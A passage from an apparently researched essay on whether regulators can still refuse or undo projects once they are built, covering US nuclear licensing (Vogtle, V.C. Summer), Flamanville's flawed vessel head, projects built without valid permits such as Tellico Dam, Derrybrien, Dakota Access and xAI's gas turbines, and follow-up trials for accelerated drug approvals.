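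But the county and state controlled the police and roads that any evacuation would need, and they were determined to keep the Shoreham plant closed. The state eventually took it over for one dollar, in a deal that left Long Island's electricity customers paying most of the plant's cost. Because the reactor had already run at low power, parts of it were radioactive, and dismantling them took until 1994.

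These cases support a narrower version of Douglas's claim. Momentum favoured the applicant once a reactor was nearly ready and the federal regulator had to make the final decision. Earlier, the regulator could stop work and order repairs, and an owner facing large further costs might then give up the project. The absence of final refusals can't show how often the threat of refusal made companies build more carefully.

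The NRC could also have been stricter before construction began. Its *NUREG-1055 1984 Report to Congress on Quality Assurance* attributed the worst construction problems to utility managers who had failed to control their projects, in some cases because their teams had never built a nuclear plant. The agency admitted that its licensing had not adequately screened companies for their ability to manage construction, which it could have checked without a finished reactor.

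### Deciding more before construction

In 1989 the NRC introduced another licensing route, the combined licence, which covers both construction and operation. The NRC settles the main safety and environmental questions before construction starts. A company can also rely on a site the NRC has already approved or a standard design it has already certified.

The NRC still has to check that the company builds what it promised. The licence therefore includes a list of inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria, known as ITAAC. Each item sets out a check and the result needed to pass, such as a flow test for a pump and the minimum flow it must reach. The company can start building before it meets these criteria, but it may not load fuel until the NRC finds that it has met them all.

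The licence for Vogtle 3, a reactor in Georgia, had 875 such items, according to the NRC's *Final Procedures for Conducting Hearings on Conformance With the Acceptance Criteria* (2016). The company carries out the checks and reports each result. NRC inspectors examine a sample of the items, including all those that concern emergency preparedness and security equipment. If something later undermines a reported result, the company must fix the problem and report again. Once the NRC finds that all the criteria are met, the list no longer binds the company, though the general safety rules still do.

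This system narrows the decision that remains after construction. The NRC sets the criteria before the company has spent the money to build, which makes it harder for either side to change the question later. But opponents lose much of their chance to reopen earlier decisions. A hearing after construction covers only whether the plant meets the criteria, and opponents must show at the outset that it fails or will fail one of them and that this would make the plant less safe.

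Opponents may also have to raise their challenge before the company has finished the tests. At least 225 days before it plans to load fuel, the company must list the remaining checks and explain how it will carry them out. Because these checks have no results yet, the NRC expects opponents to challenge the proposed procedures. The law also requires the NRC to decide the case before the planned fuel loading if at all possible, and lets it allow temporary operation during a hearing if it finds this safe enough.

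Opponents of nuclear power went to court to challenge the limits on later hearings, but the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the limits in 1992. According to ELR's summary of the ruling, *Nuclear Info. Resource Serv. v. NRC* (1992), the law required a hearing but did not require the NRC to rehear issues it had already decided. If important new information appeared during construction, anyone with an interest in the matter could ask the NRC to modify the licence, and a court could review its response. The dissenting judges thought the case moot because Congress had already passed legislation to streamline licensing. The Energy Policy Act of 1992 then wrote the new system into federal law.

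Under the new route, much still had to be settled after construction began. The NRC granted the licences for Vogtle 3 and 4 in February 2012. King (2026), the NRC's chief of staff operations, recalls in *NRC Regulatory Pathways and Licensing Readiness for Near Term Large Light-Water Reactor* that design problems at Vogtle and at the similar V.C. Summer project in South Carolina led to numerous licence amendments. The company could make some other changes without asking the NRC first. When a change did need an amendment, the company could often ask to keep building at its own risk while the NRC considered the request. This was similar to the 1956 arrangement on a smaller scale, since a company built first and then waited for approval of what it had built.

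Amendments also merged or removed many items on the list, and Southern Nuclear, the company in charge, reported that it had completed 398 for Unit 3. In 2021, NRC inspectors found that builders had not kept safety-related cables far enough from other cables, which the company had to correct before loading fuel. The NRC made its final finding for Unit 3 in August 2022, more than ten years after granting the licence, and the company loaded the fuel that October. According to King, Unit 3 entered service in July 2023 and Unit 4 in April 2024. Together the units cost more than $30 billion.

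Vogtle shows that a regulator can hold back a very expensive plant until the company corrects known faults. Every fault there could be corrected, so the NRC never had to decide whether to keep the plant shut permanently. It did not face that decision at V.C. Summer either, because the owners stopped construction in 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

In May 2025, an executive order directed the NRC to reform its rules and speed up its decisions. King says the staff now aims to decide on applications within 18 months of accepting them. In August 2025, the NRC extended the life of its design certifications from 15 years to 40, so a company can rely on an earlier approval for longer. The staff is also looking for ways to let companies build, before they have a licence, parts with no reasonable connection to safety. It is preparing guidance on nuclear components made in a factory before anyone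 has applied to build the plant.

Anyone who wants to finish the two V.C. Summer reactors has to find out what condition they are in after years of neglect and whether the records still match the equipment. Under a 1987 NRC policy, reinstating a licence would involve verifying such things. King says the company won't have to gather this information before it gets a new licence. Instead, the staff plans to propose licence conditions that set out how the company would make the assessment afterwards.

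The practical argument for granting the licence before a full survey is that surveying two half-built reactors costs a lot, and a company may not want to pay for it without a licence. The NRC will also still have to find that the reactors meet every acceptance criterion before anyone loads fuel. But if the survey reveals serious damage, the regulator will learn about it from a company that already has a licence, and probably a workforce and a schedule. It would be safer to first survey the parts that are hardest to repair.

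### The vessel head at Flamanville

Flamanville 3, on the coast of Normandy, had a narrower problem that lasted more than ten years. The electricity company EDF poured the first concrete for the reactor buildings in December 2007. The reactor's pressure vessel is a thick steel container for the nuclear fuel, with a removable lid called the closure head. Its maker, Areva, whose reactor business is now called Framatome, had to qualify its manufacturing methods under rules from 2005. The French nuclear safety authority, ASN, reminded Areva about this in July 2007, according to ASN's *Background to the discovery of the anomaly affecting the Flamanville EPR reactor* (2015).

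The Flamanville EPR's reactor vessel went into the building in January 2014 (World Nuclear News, *Flamanville EPR reaches full power*). Late that year, Areva tested a similar vessel head and found an area with too much carbon, which weakened the steel. In April 2015, ASN announced that the problem affected the vessel's closure head and rounded bottom (*Flamanville EPR reactor vessel manufacturing anomalies*, 2015). The critic Yves Marignac warned that the future of the whole project was at stake, for reasons he gives in *Fabrication Flaws in the Pressure Vessel of the EPR Flamanville-3*, but construction continued while Areva did further tests.

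Areva sent ASN its conclusions in December 2016. ASN published its draft view in June 2017 and its formal opinion that October. It accepted the vessel because tests showed the steel was strong enough to avoid a sudden fracture, even with the worst flaw ASN considered. As a precaution, it wanted EDF to inspect the affected steel throughout the reactor's life. EDF could do this for the bottom of the vessel, but nobody had shown that it could inspect the head. ASN (2017) therefore said that EDF could not use the head beyond 2024, and the ASN (2018) authorisation made that limit binding in October 2018.

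ASN based the end-of-2024 deadline on how quickly EDF could get a replacement head, not on a calculation of when the steel would become unsafe. In its June 2017 notice, ASN explained that a new head would take about seven years to make and could be ready by then. EDF still hoped at the time to avoid replacing the head, according to World Nuclear News' *EDF 'aims to prove' Flamanville 3 reactor cap can stay*.

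The reactor then ran late. In 2018, EDF expected to start it in autumn 2019, allowing about five years of use before the deadline. By 2023, EDF expected to start it in early 2024 and to receive the new head at the end of that summer. Framatome asked ASN to let it wait until the first refuelling outage to replace the head, which it expected to be 15 to 18 months after the start.

ASN agreed in May 2023. The old head would still be used less than ASN had allowed for in 2018, and EDF would avoid a separate shutdown in 2024 to replace it. ASN (2023) added that if the project was significantly delayed again, EDF would have to reconsider fitting the new head before start-up. The notice did not specify how long a delay would count as significant.

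EDF loaded the fuel in May 2024, and the first chain reaction followed in September, according to ASN's 2024 annual report. The reactor shut down for its first refuelling on 26 September 2026, more than 28 months after fuel loading and almost 21 months after the original deadline for replacing the head.

ASN appears to have formally extended the deadline for the replacement only once, in 2023. That extension tied the replacement to a refuelling outage instead of a date, so every delay to the outage also delayed the replacement, without a new request to ASN. Some press accounts describe a deadline that kept slipping, and krone.at's *Stärkster Atomreaktor Frankreichs geht vom Netz* reports that the regulator postponed it several times.

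ASN's decision looks reasonable if the main worry is how long the old head was in use. It served for about two years after the first chain reaction, compared with the five that ASN had expected in 2018. By late September 2026, the reactor had produced 9.9 terawatt-hours of electricity, according to Boursorama's *Nucléaire : l'EPR de Flamanville à l'arrêt samedi pour sa première inspection approfondie*. That equals less than nine months at its full net output of 1,600 megawatts. This suggests that the extension did not lead to more wear than the original plan would have, though it isn't a direct measure of how the steel aged.

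The case against the extension is that EDF could have fitted the new head before the old one became radioactive. When the first chain reaction took place, the new head was due within weeks. Waiting would have further delayed a reactor that was already about twelve years late, and the work might have taken months. But EDF would have replaced the part it couldn't inspect, and done so before the reactor produced any power. EDF now has to store the old head, which weighs almost 100 tonnes, on the site for two years and then send it to a radioactive waste facility.

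The extension seems defensible, since the head got less use than ASN had originally accepted and the replacement is now going ahead. ASN's decision to accept the vessel in 2017 was harder. Enerdata's *Flamanville EPR vessel will be fit for service until 2024 (France)* said that rejecting it would have been disastrous for EDF and added billions of euros to the cost. ASN had technical reasons, and they may have been right, but it is impossible to know whether it would have accepted the same steel if the vessel had still been in the workshop, where Areva could have started again.

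In April 2026 the regulator, called ASNR since a merger in 2025, authorised EDF to replace the head (ASNR, *Décision n° CODEP-DCN-2026-025339*, 2026). In July, its inspectors found EDF's preparations for the outage broadly suitable but noted errors and omissions in the paperwork (ASNR, *Lettre de suite de l'inspection du 1er juillet 2026*, 2026). On 1 October, EDF was still shutting the reactor down and had not yet replaced the head when a faulty instrument set off the reactor's safety systems (*350 jours d'arrêt et déjà un incident*, 2026). The regulator said the incident did not affect people or the environment. The outage should last about 350 days, until September 2027.

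ASNR now wants to check the design and manufacture of such equipment earlier, to avoid dealing with faults too late. According to its report for 2025, it reviewed the design of the first major components for France's next reactors, the EPR 2, before manufacturers began production. If it finds a weakness at that stage, the manufacturer can change a drawing or forge another piece of steel before the reactor is finished.

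## Can a project built without a sound permit be undone?

The reactor companies had permission for their work, and the regulator had to decide what to allow next. Other projects are built with no permit, or with one that a court later finds unlawful. Opponents of such a project only have to prove that it lacks valid permission, not that it is dangerous. Many of these projects survive even though this should make them easier to refuse.

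Courts and agencies have several tools for dealing with projects built without a sound permit. A court can issue an injunction, which orders someone to do something or, more often, to stop doing it, and can punish anyone who disobeys. American judges usually weigh the harm to each side and the public interest before issuing one. A court can also set a permit aside, which American lawyers call vacatur. This cancels the permission but doesn't itself shut the project down, so if the owner carries on, someone still has to enforce the law.

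A milder option is for a court to send the decision back to the agency for correction while leaving the permit in force. *Remand Without Vacatur*, a set of recommendations from ACUS, a federal body that studies how agencies work, counts more than seventy decisions in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. did this. That court weighs the seriousness of the agency's mistakes against the disruption that cancelling the permit would cause, a test that *Remand Without Vacatur in a Changing Environment* traces to *Allied-Signal*. Disruption grows as a project nears completion and people come to rely on it, so a developer that keeps building during a lawsuit improves its chances of keeping a flawed permit.

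Finally, an agency can retrospectively grant the permission a developer needed before construction. Ireland calls this substitute consent and grants it only in "exceptional circumstances", according to Agriland. The process may include a full assessment that could end in refusal, or involve little more than a fine and paperwork.

| Case | What was missing | What already existed | What the court or agency ordered | What happened |
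|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tellico Dam, Tennessee | Compliance with the Endangered Species Act | A nearly complete dam | The US Supreme Court upheld an injunction in 1978 | Congress exempted the dam in 1979, and the valley was flooded |
| Derrybrien wind farm, Ireland | An adequate environmental assessment | 70 working turbines | The EU court fined Ireland in 2019; the planning board refused retrospective consent in 2022 | The owner closed the wind farm |
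| Dakota Access pipeline, North Dakota | A full environmental study of a lake crossing | A working oil pipeline | Courts cancelled the permission for the crossing but did not stop the oil | The agency granted permission again in May 2026 |
| Vanashakti litigation, India | Environmental clearance before construction | Many finished and half-finished projects | The Supreme Court banned late clearances in May 2025 and recalled the ban in November | Late clearances became possible again |
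| xAI's gas turbines, Memphis and Southaven | Air permits | Up to 35 turbines at one site and 69 at the other | Regulators permitted some turbines later and exempted others; a judge rejected the exemption in October 2026 | Some turbines left; at the end of October the judge had yet to rule on a shutdown |

### The dam that Congress rescued

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power agency, started building the Tellico Dam in 1967. In 1973 a biologist found a small fish called the snail darter in the river that the dam would flood. Later that year Congress passed the Endangered Species Act, which forbids federal agencies to jeopardise the survival of endangered species, but TVA went on building the dam.

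When opponents sued, the trial judge refused to stop the dam. He said their reading of the law would require a court to halt a finished dam even if someone discovered the fish the day before the reservoir was due to fill. According to the extract in Open Casebook, he could not "conceive that Congress intended such a result". The appeals court disagreed and ordered a permanent injunction.

In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the US Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold the injunction against completing the dam, although the dam was "virtually completed" and had cost more than $100 million. The majority found that the Endangered Species Act did not let judges weigh the fish's survival against the money. Congress had kept funding the dam each year, but the Court held that those spending measures did not exempt it from the Act.

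This was close to the fixed safety standard in the plant example, but it held for only about fifteen months. Justice Lewis Powell had predicted in his dissent that Congress would change the law, and it did, twice. Congress first set up a committee of senior officials who could grant exemptions, but in January 1979 the committee unanimously refused one for Tellico. Charles Schultze, President Carter's chief economic adviser, observed that the dam wasn't worth finishing even counting only the remaining cost. The dam's supporters then added an exemption to a spending bill, which Carter signed, and TVA filled the reservoir that November.

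Sunk cost therefore explains less about the Tellico Dam than one might expect. The committee ignored the money already spent and refused to exempt the dam, which went ahead because its supporters had the votes to change the law. The fish survived. Biologists had moved some to other rivers and later found more elsewhere, and the US Fish and Wildlife Service took it off the endangered list in 2022. But the farms and Cherokee sites in the valley are still under water.

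### The wind farm that closed

The Derrybrien wind farm stands on a peat-covered mountain in County Galway. In October 2003, during construction, a landslide displaced half a million cubic metres of peat, according to Galway Bay FM's *An Bord Pleanala refuses substitute consent for Derrybrien windfarm*. The builder, a subsidiary of the mostly state-owned electricity company ESB, finished construction anyway, and the turbines started running in 2006.

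The EU's Court of Justice ruled against Ireland in July 2008 because nobody had properly assessed the environmental impact of the Derrybrien wind farm. The wind farm kept operating, and in November 2019 the court fined Ireland €5 million plus €15,000 for each further day it failed to comply, citing the "seriousness and duration" of the failure (The Journal). ESB's subsidiary applied for substitute consent in August 2020 (Irish government, *European Commission confirms closing of Derrybrien infringement case*).

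An Bord Pleanála, the national planning board, refused on 4 February 2022. It found that repairs since the landslide had not fully dealt with the damage. ESB (2022) then paused the turbines, and in March it announced it would decommission all 70.

The daily fines came to €12,225,000 for the 815 days between the judgment and the refusal, bringing the total to just over €17.2 million. The state paid this, so the wind farm's owner, which could have ended the breach sooner, had much less reason to hurry than the government did. Wind farms in Ireland typically produce somewhat under 30% of what they could at full power, so this one, with a capacity of 59.5 megawatts, would have generated roughly 400 megawatt-hours a day. If the owner had paid the daily fine, it would have added about €37 to the cost of each megawatt-hour, enough to matter to any power company.

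The fines didn't directly require closure either. The housing minister told the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (2022), that Ireland had to put the wind farm through a proper assessment. Consent after such an assessment would presumably have ended the fines too. But the board refused consent, and the European Commission accepted the refusal as compliance. According to the Irish government, clearing and restoring the site was then a matter for the owner and Galway County Council.

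A regulator can reject a finished project. But the refusal came more than 13 years after the first EU judgment, when the turbines had already run for about 16 of the 20 to 25 years they usually last. Closing them in 2008 would have protected the mountain for longer and cost the owner much more.

### The pipeline that never stopped

The Dakota Access pipeline carries up to 750,000 barrels of oil a day from North Dakota to Illinois. It crosses under Lake Oahe, a reservoir just upstream of the Standing Rock Sioux reservation. To use the federal land there, the company needed an easement (a right to use someone else's land for a particular purpose) from the US Army Corps of Engineers. The Corps granted one in 2017 without preparing an environmental impact statement, the most thorough kind of environmental study under American law.

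In 2020 a federal judge ruled that the Army Corps of Engineers should have done a full environmental study before granting an easement for the Dakota Access Pipeline. He cancelled the easement and ordered the company to shut the pipeline down and empty it. In 2021 the appeals court upheld the cancellation but reversed the shutdown order, because the judge had not made the findings that an injunction requires (*D.C. Circuit Upholds Vacatur and Remand of Dakota Access Pipeline Easement*).

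The company was left with a working pipeline on federal land and no easement for it. The Corps could have tried to shut the pipeline down but let it keep running during the study. The Standing Rock Sioux Tribe sued again in late 2024, arguing that the pipeline could not lawfully operate without an easement. News From The States reports that the judge dismissed the case because it was up to the Corps whether to let the pipeline operate while the study was under way.

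On 21 May 2026 the Corps decided to grant an easement again, with extra conditions (DRG News, 2026). These include better leak detection and monitoring, according to Insurance Journal's *US Finalizes Easement for Dakota Access Crude Oil Pipeline* (2026). The conditions may be worth having, but the crossing had been without an easement for almost six years. It was never closed during that time, even temporarily, although there was a real possibility that the easement would be refused.

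North Dakota's governor, Kelly Armstrong, welcomed the decision and said that the pipeline had "operated safely for nearly nine years" (North Dakota Governor's Office). This record counts in the pipeline's favour, since the tribe's main fear is a spill into its water, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if the chance of a serious spill under the lake were an alarmingly high 5% a year, there would be a 63% chance of nine years without one (0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63).

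### How often does a second look change the decision?

An agency that loses in court can often make the same decision again with better reasons. Daugirdas notes in *Evaluating Remand Without Vacatur* that an agency may re-enact a rule with a new justification even after a court has cancelled it. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes a case that went to the federal appeals court in Washington at least twice before the agency readopted the same formula with a revised analysis and won.

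The systematic evidence is old. Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott, two law professors, studied federal cases from the 1980s and found that challengers eventually obtained major changes in about 40% of the decisions that courts sent back, so most of these victories in court did not lead to a major change. The cases ranged from labour disputes to pollution rules. The rate for finished construction projects could well be lower, since the agency would have to give up more by reversing its decision.

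In May 2025 the US Supreme Court gave agencies more protection from such challenges. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned a planned 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of a remote part of Utah. An appeals court had cancelled the approval, partly because the environmental study didn't adequately cover the extra drilling and refining the railway would lead to. The justices reversed that ruling without dissent. They told judges to defer to agencies about how much a study should cover, and said that a flawed study doesn't necessarily justify cancelling an approval if there is no reason to think the agency would refuse the project after correcting the study.

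The Dakota Access court considered whether the Corps could justify skipping the full study, rather than whether it could ultimately justify the easement. Under the *Seven County* approach, the pipeline might well have kept its easement throughout.

There is a good case for the newer approach, because if an agency is going to approve a project anyway, cancelling the permit delays the project by years without changing the outcome. But it is hard for opponents to show that a missing study would have changed the agency's decision when they don't know what the study would have found. The agency also has less reason to do the work properly the first time if the approval is likely to survive either way.

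### India's argument about demolition

Indian law requires many large projects to get environmental clearance before construction. In 2017 and 2021 the government created routes to clearance for projects that had gone ahead without it. According to Bhatt & Joshi Associates, a law firm, the environment ministry maintained that the 2021 procedure only gave it a way to penalise existing violators. The environmental group Vanashakti challenged both measures.

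In May 2025 two judges of India's Supreme Court struck down the rules that let projects obtain environmental clearance late, and barred the government from granting such clearances in future (LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Recalls Vanashakti Judgment*). They left existing late clearances in place. The judges didn't order the demolition of any particular building, but they removed the main way for a project without clearance to become legal.

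Property developers asked the court to reconsider. On 18 November 2025 a three-judge bench voted two to one to recall the ruling and send the issue for a fresh hearing. The majority relied on earlier judgments that had allowed late clearance in exceptional circumstances. It also warned of "devastating effects" on finished and nearly finished projects, according to Mongabay India's *Supreme Court rolls back order banning post facto environmental clearance* (2025). Rau's IAS's *Retrospective Environmental Clearances*, a set of study notes for civil service candidates, puts the value of the projects at risk at about 200 billion rupees and lists hospitals, medical colleges and airports among them.

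Demolishing a project built without a sound permit can do the public more harm than the breach did. If a public hospital lacks a clearance that it would easily have obtained, knocking it down punishes patients for an official's mistake. Demolition also produces dust and rubble, and rebuilding the same hospital with the right papers would cause more pollution.

Justice Ujjal Bhuyan, who had also sat on the May bench, dissented. He called retrospective clearance "anathema" to environmental law because it contradicts the precautionary principle, which calls for guarding against serious harm before it is certain (Tripathi, in *Supreme Court judge says ex post facto clearance goes against environmental law*). Law and Other Things' *Nature vs. Necessity* similarly objects that the majority gave priority to making polluters pay. A developer that can always pay afterwards may treat the payment as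 another construction cost.

The dissent seems right about future projects, and the majority about at least some existing ones. The hospital is the most sympathetic example, but a general route to late clearance also helps a developer that built luxury flats on a wetland without clearance. The Irish approach lies between automatic clearance and demolition. Each owner has to apply, and a board that is prepared to refuse examines the actual damage. India could also let essential buildings stay and fine the developer more than it gained by skipping clearance.

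### Temporary turbines at xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, needed electricity for its data centres faster than the local grid could supply it. In 2024 it began running gas turbines at its first site in Memphis, Tennessee, without an air permit, under an exemption that allowed this for 364 days (The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company*). Opponents counted as many as 35 turbines. The county health department granted a permit in July 2025, by which time the site had been running on turbines for more than a year, according to Wittenberg (2026), in *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*. The permit covered 15 turbines, and xAI removed 20 others.

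The company did much the same on a larger scale in Southaven, across the state line in Mississippi, to power its second data centre, Colossus 2. In July 2025 the state's environmental regulator, MDEQ, wrote that the turbines would not need permits because they were on trailers, and so "mobile", and would run for less than 12 months. There were 18 turbines at first, 46 by May 2026 and 69 by July. Rozier (2026) reports in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* that MDEQ told reporters xAI did not have to notify it when it added more.

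The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said in January 2026 that turbines like these did need permits. Soon afterwards, journalists used a thermal camera on a drone to film 15 of them running without permits (Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*). In March, Mississippi's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines for the site, with a total capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, but the permit did not cover the turbines on trailers.

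The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) sued in April. It alleged that the 27 turbines then on the site could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and it asked the court to stop xAI from running them. In June the Justice Department asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the suit threatened the power supply for AI that "supports the Department of War's military operations" (Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Says xAI Gas Turbines Needed for National Security* (2026)). By July the EPA was backing that request (Kanu and Wittenberg's *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* (2026)), although it had said six months earlier that the turbines needed permits.

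As the 12-month limit approached, MDEQ and xAI agreed on 30 July on a schedule for retiring the temporary turbines, starting on 18 August. Because the permanent turbines were late, 13 of the temporary ones could stay past their original deadline, three of them for up to five more months. Flamanville's vessel head got more time in a similar way, but at Southaven the 12-month limit was one of MDEQ's two reasons for saying that the turbines needed no permit.

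Judge Debra Brown refused the Justice Department's request on 19 October and xAI's own request for dismissal on 30 October. In the second ruling, she held that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air pollution plan (The Vanguard USA, *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*). MDEQ replied that it was not a party to the case and was not bound by the order. In November, the permit board upheld its approval of the 41 permanent turbines after a two-day hearing (Ireland 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (Setty 2026) reports that the federal government asked at the end of that month for permission to appeal the refusal to dismiss the case.

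The NAACP has also asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the turbines before a full trial. Brown wrote in her first ruling that she did not consider the government's national security concerns relevant, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. Those concerns could matter more to the injunction, since judges usually consider the public interest when deciding whether to grant one. By then, xAI and the government can also point to everyone who depends on the data centre.

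MDEQ has been stricter about water. In July it found that xAI's subsidiary had started building on about 30 acres in Southaven without the permits that control polluted runoff, and it threatened the maximum penalty of $25,000 a day. The company told investors that the fines might reach $6.1 million (La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*), about 0.03% of the data centre's planned $20 billion cost. The NAACP wants larger penalties under the Clean Air Act, up to $124,400 a day, but a single violation lasting a whole year would still cost only about $45 million. A company that expects to gain more than that by starting a few months early has little reason to wait for a permit.

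### What made a project stoppable

How hard a project is to remove does not explain these outcomes very well. The trailer-mounted turbines were the easiest to remove, and xAI had already taken away 20 in Memphis, but the Southaven regulator let the number grow. Derrybrien closed even though it had 70 towers on unstable peat.

It seems to matter more who would suffer if the project stopped. Other power stations could replace the output of one small, ageing wind farm. Stopping Dakota Access would have affected oil producers across North Dakota, and the federal government says the Southaven turbines support the military. Tellico also fits this pattern, at least until Congress stepped in. The reservoir hadn't been filled, so nobody depended on it yet, and an injunction caused less disruption than it would have a year after the valley flooded.

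The cases also differ in who made the final decision. Derrybrien's owner had to persuade a planning board that was willing to refuse. The Corps and MDEQ were judging projects they had already allowed, so a refusal would have looked like an admission of error. Judges were often tougher, but the Dakota Access ruling left the Corps to decide whether the oil should stop, and at Tellico, Congress overruled the judges. In these cases, officials rarely lacked the legal power to stop a project; more often, they didn't want to use it.

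Five famous cases are too small and biased a sample to establish any of this firmly. They can show how a regulator loses the ability to undo a project, but not how often that happens. Most agency decisions never reach a court, and the ones that do tend to involve expensive projects and determined opponents. Developers that stop work after a warning letter, or never start because they fear an injunction, don't make the news, and counting them would make the law look stronger. Councils that quietly approve illegal extensions also go unreported. There may be thousands of these approvals, and counting them would make the law look weaker.

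## Do drug companies meet the conditions of early approval?

Approval of a medicine is easier to reverse than approval of a building, because pharmacies can stop dispensing the medicine and most patients can take something else. Medicines therefore show how well conditions set for after approval work when the approval is fairly easy to undo. Regulators have also granted hundreds of early approvals, so researchers can count the outcomes instead of relying on a few famous cases.

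### How a drug goes on sale before the proof

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally wants evidence that a drug helps patients live longer, feel better or function better. For serious diseases, it can instead grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate measure, such as the size of a tumour or the amount of virus in the blood. A smaller tumour may not itself help a patient, but doctors hope it means a longer life. By law, the drug's effect on that measure must be "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", a test the FDA quotes in *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025).

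The company first runs a fairly small trial to show this effect. If the FDA accepts the result, it approves the drug and agrees with the company on deadlines for a confirmatory trial, which should show whether the drug benefits patients. The company sells the drug in the meantime. If the confirmatory trial succeeds, the FDA converts the accelerated approval into a full one. If the trial fails or takes too long, the FDA can ask the company to withdraw the drug, and it can start withdrawal proceedings if the company refuses. Many drugs have several approved uses, so a company may lose one and keep selling the drug for the others.

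The FDA created this pathway in 1992, when people with AIDS were dying before ordinary trials could finish. In the first ten years, treatments for infectious diseases made up 65% of accelerated approvals (Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues, 2022, *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*). The HIV drugs saquinavir and indinavir reached American patients this way in late 1995 and early 1996, and doctors combined them with older drugs. US deaths from HIV fell by almost half between 1996 and 1997. It's hard to say how much of that fall depended on early approval, but many more people would surely have died if the drugs had been held back several more years for proof.

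Most accelerated approvals are now for cancer drugs. Accelerated approval brings these drugs to patients about three years sooner, according to an estimate cited in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). One of them, pembrolizumab, has become a standard treatment for melanoma and lung cancer.

The European Union has offered conditional marketing authorisation since 2006 and had granted 89 by the end of 2023, according to *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines*. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses the drug, and the European Commission decides whether to authorise it. The drug's benefits must appear to outweigh its risks, and the company must be likely to supply fuller evidence later. The Commission attaches "specific obligations", which are usually trials with due dates.

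An American accelerated approval continues until someone ends it. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* explains that a European conditional authorisation has to be renewed every year until the evidence is complete. This should put European regulators in a stronger position, because the company has to come back to them each year.

Regulators rarely refuse to renew a conditional approval. *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* (Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues, 2026) followed 26 cancer medicines until March 2025. Only one, the myeloma drug belantamab mafodotin, lost its authorisation because the EMA recommended against renewal. Fourteen were still conditional, and for four of those the last deadline for data had passed, although some of the companies may have delivered their data and been waiting for a decision. For half of the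 26 medicines, the last deadline was about four years or more after approval. In a yearly review before then, regulators can check that a trial is making progress, but often not whether the drug works.

### How many drugs passed the later test?

Tibau, Hwang and colleagues looked at every accelerated approval of a cancer drug from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 61% of them to full approval, companies or the FDA had withdrawn 18%, and the rest were unresolved. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* (Omae, Onishi and colleagues, 2022) found a higher conversion rate for drugs outside cancer, but 23 of the 57 approvals it covered were for HIV.

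Two other American studies cover more recent periods. *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024), a release from the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), describes Ian Liu and colleagues' study of cancer approvals from 2013 to 2017. In *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (2026), Du, Zhang and Yang counted approvals based on trials that gave every patient the drug and so had no comparison group.

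| Study | Approvals counted | Followed until | Full approval | Withdrawn | Unresolved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibau and colleagues | 166 US cancer approvals, 1992–2022 | August 2024 | 61% | 18% | 20% | 3.1 years to full approval, 3.8 to withdrawal |
| Liu and colleagues, in AACR | 46 US cancer approvals, 2013–2017 | Median of 6.3 years | 63% | 22% | 15% | 3.6 years to either outcome by the end of the period |
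| Du and colleagues | 161 US cancer approvals without a comparison group, 1992–2025 | August 2025 | 44% | 14% | 42% | – |
| Omae and colleagues | 57 US approvals outside cancer, 1992–2018 | January 2022 | 75% | 7% | 18% | 4.4 years to full approval |
| Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues | 26 EU cancer medicines, 2017–2022 | March 2025 | 38% | 8% | 54% | 4.5 years to either outcome |

The studies in the third and fifth rows include many recent approvals, whose trials may not have been due yet, so the large unresolved shares don't show that companies were neglecting their trials. Liu's sample is the fairest test of the later condition, because every company had more than five years to meet it.

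Full approval doesn't necessarily mean that a drug helps patients live longer. Of the 102 converted cancer approvals in Tibau's study, only 34 had a confirmatory trial that showed longer survival. Quality-of-life results were available for 35 of the trials, and 14 of those showed an improvement. Among the approvals that Liu studied, the FDA had converted 63%, but only 43% of the drugs had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials.

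The gap arises because the FDA often accepts another surrogate as confirmation. Liu and colleagues also examined 48 conversions of approvals granted between 2013 and 2023. The FDA relied on survival in 40% of them and on progression-free survival, which is how long patients live before their cancer gets worse, in 44%. In seven cases it relied on tumour response, which is usually the basis for the early approval too.

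There is a case for accepting such evidence, because a trial can miss a real gain in survival if the gain is small or if patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their cancer grows. But Edward Cliff, the study's senior author, said in the AACR release that once the FDA converts an approval, it has a harder time getting further trials finished on time or withdrawing the drug.

### Late trials and failed trials

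FDA staff informally call an approval "delinquent" if the company has missed its trial deadlines and "dangling" if the trial has failed to confirm a benefit but the drug is still on sale. When a trial is late, the regulator doesn't yet know whether the drug works, but a failed trial is some evidence that it doesn't, and the regulator has to decide what to do.

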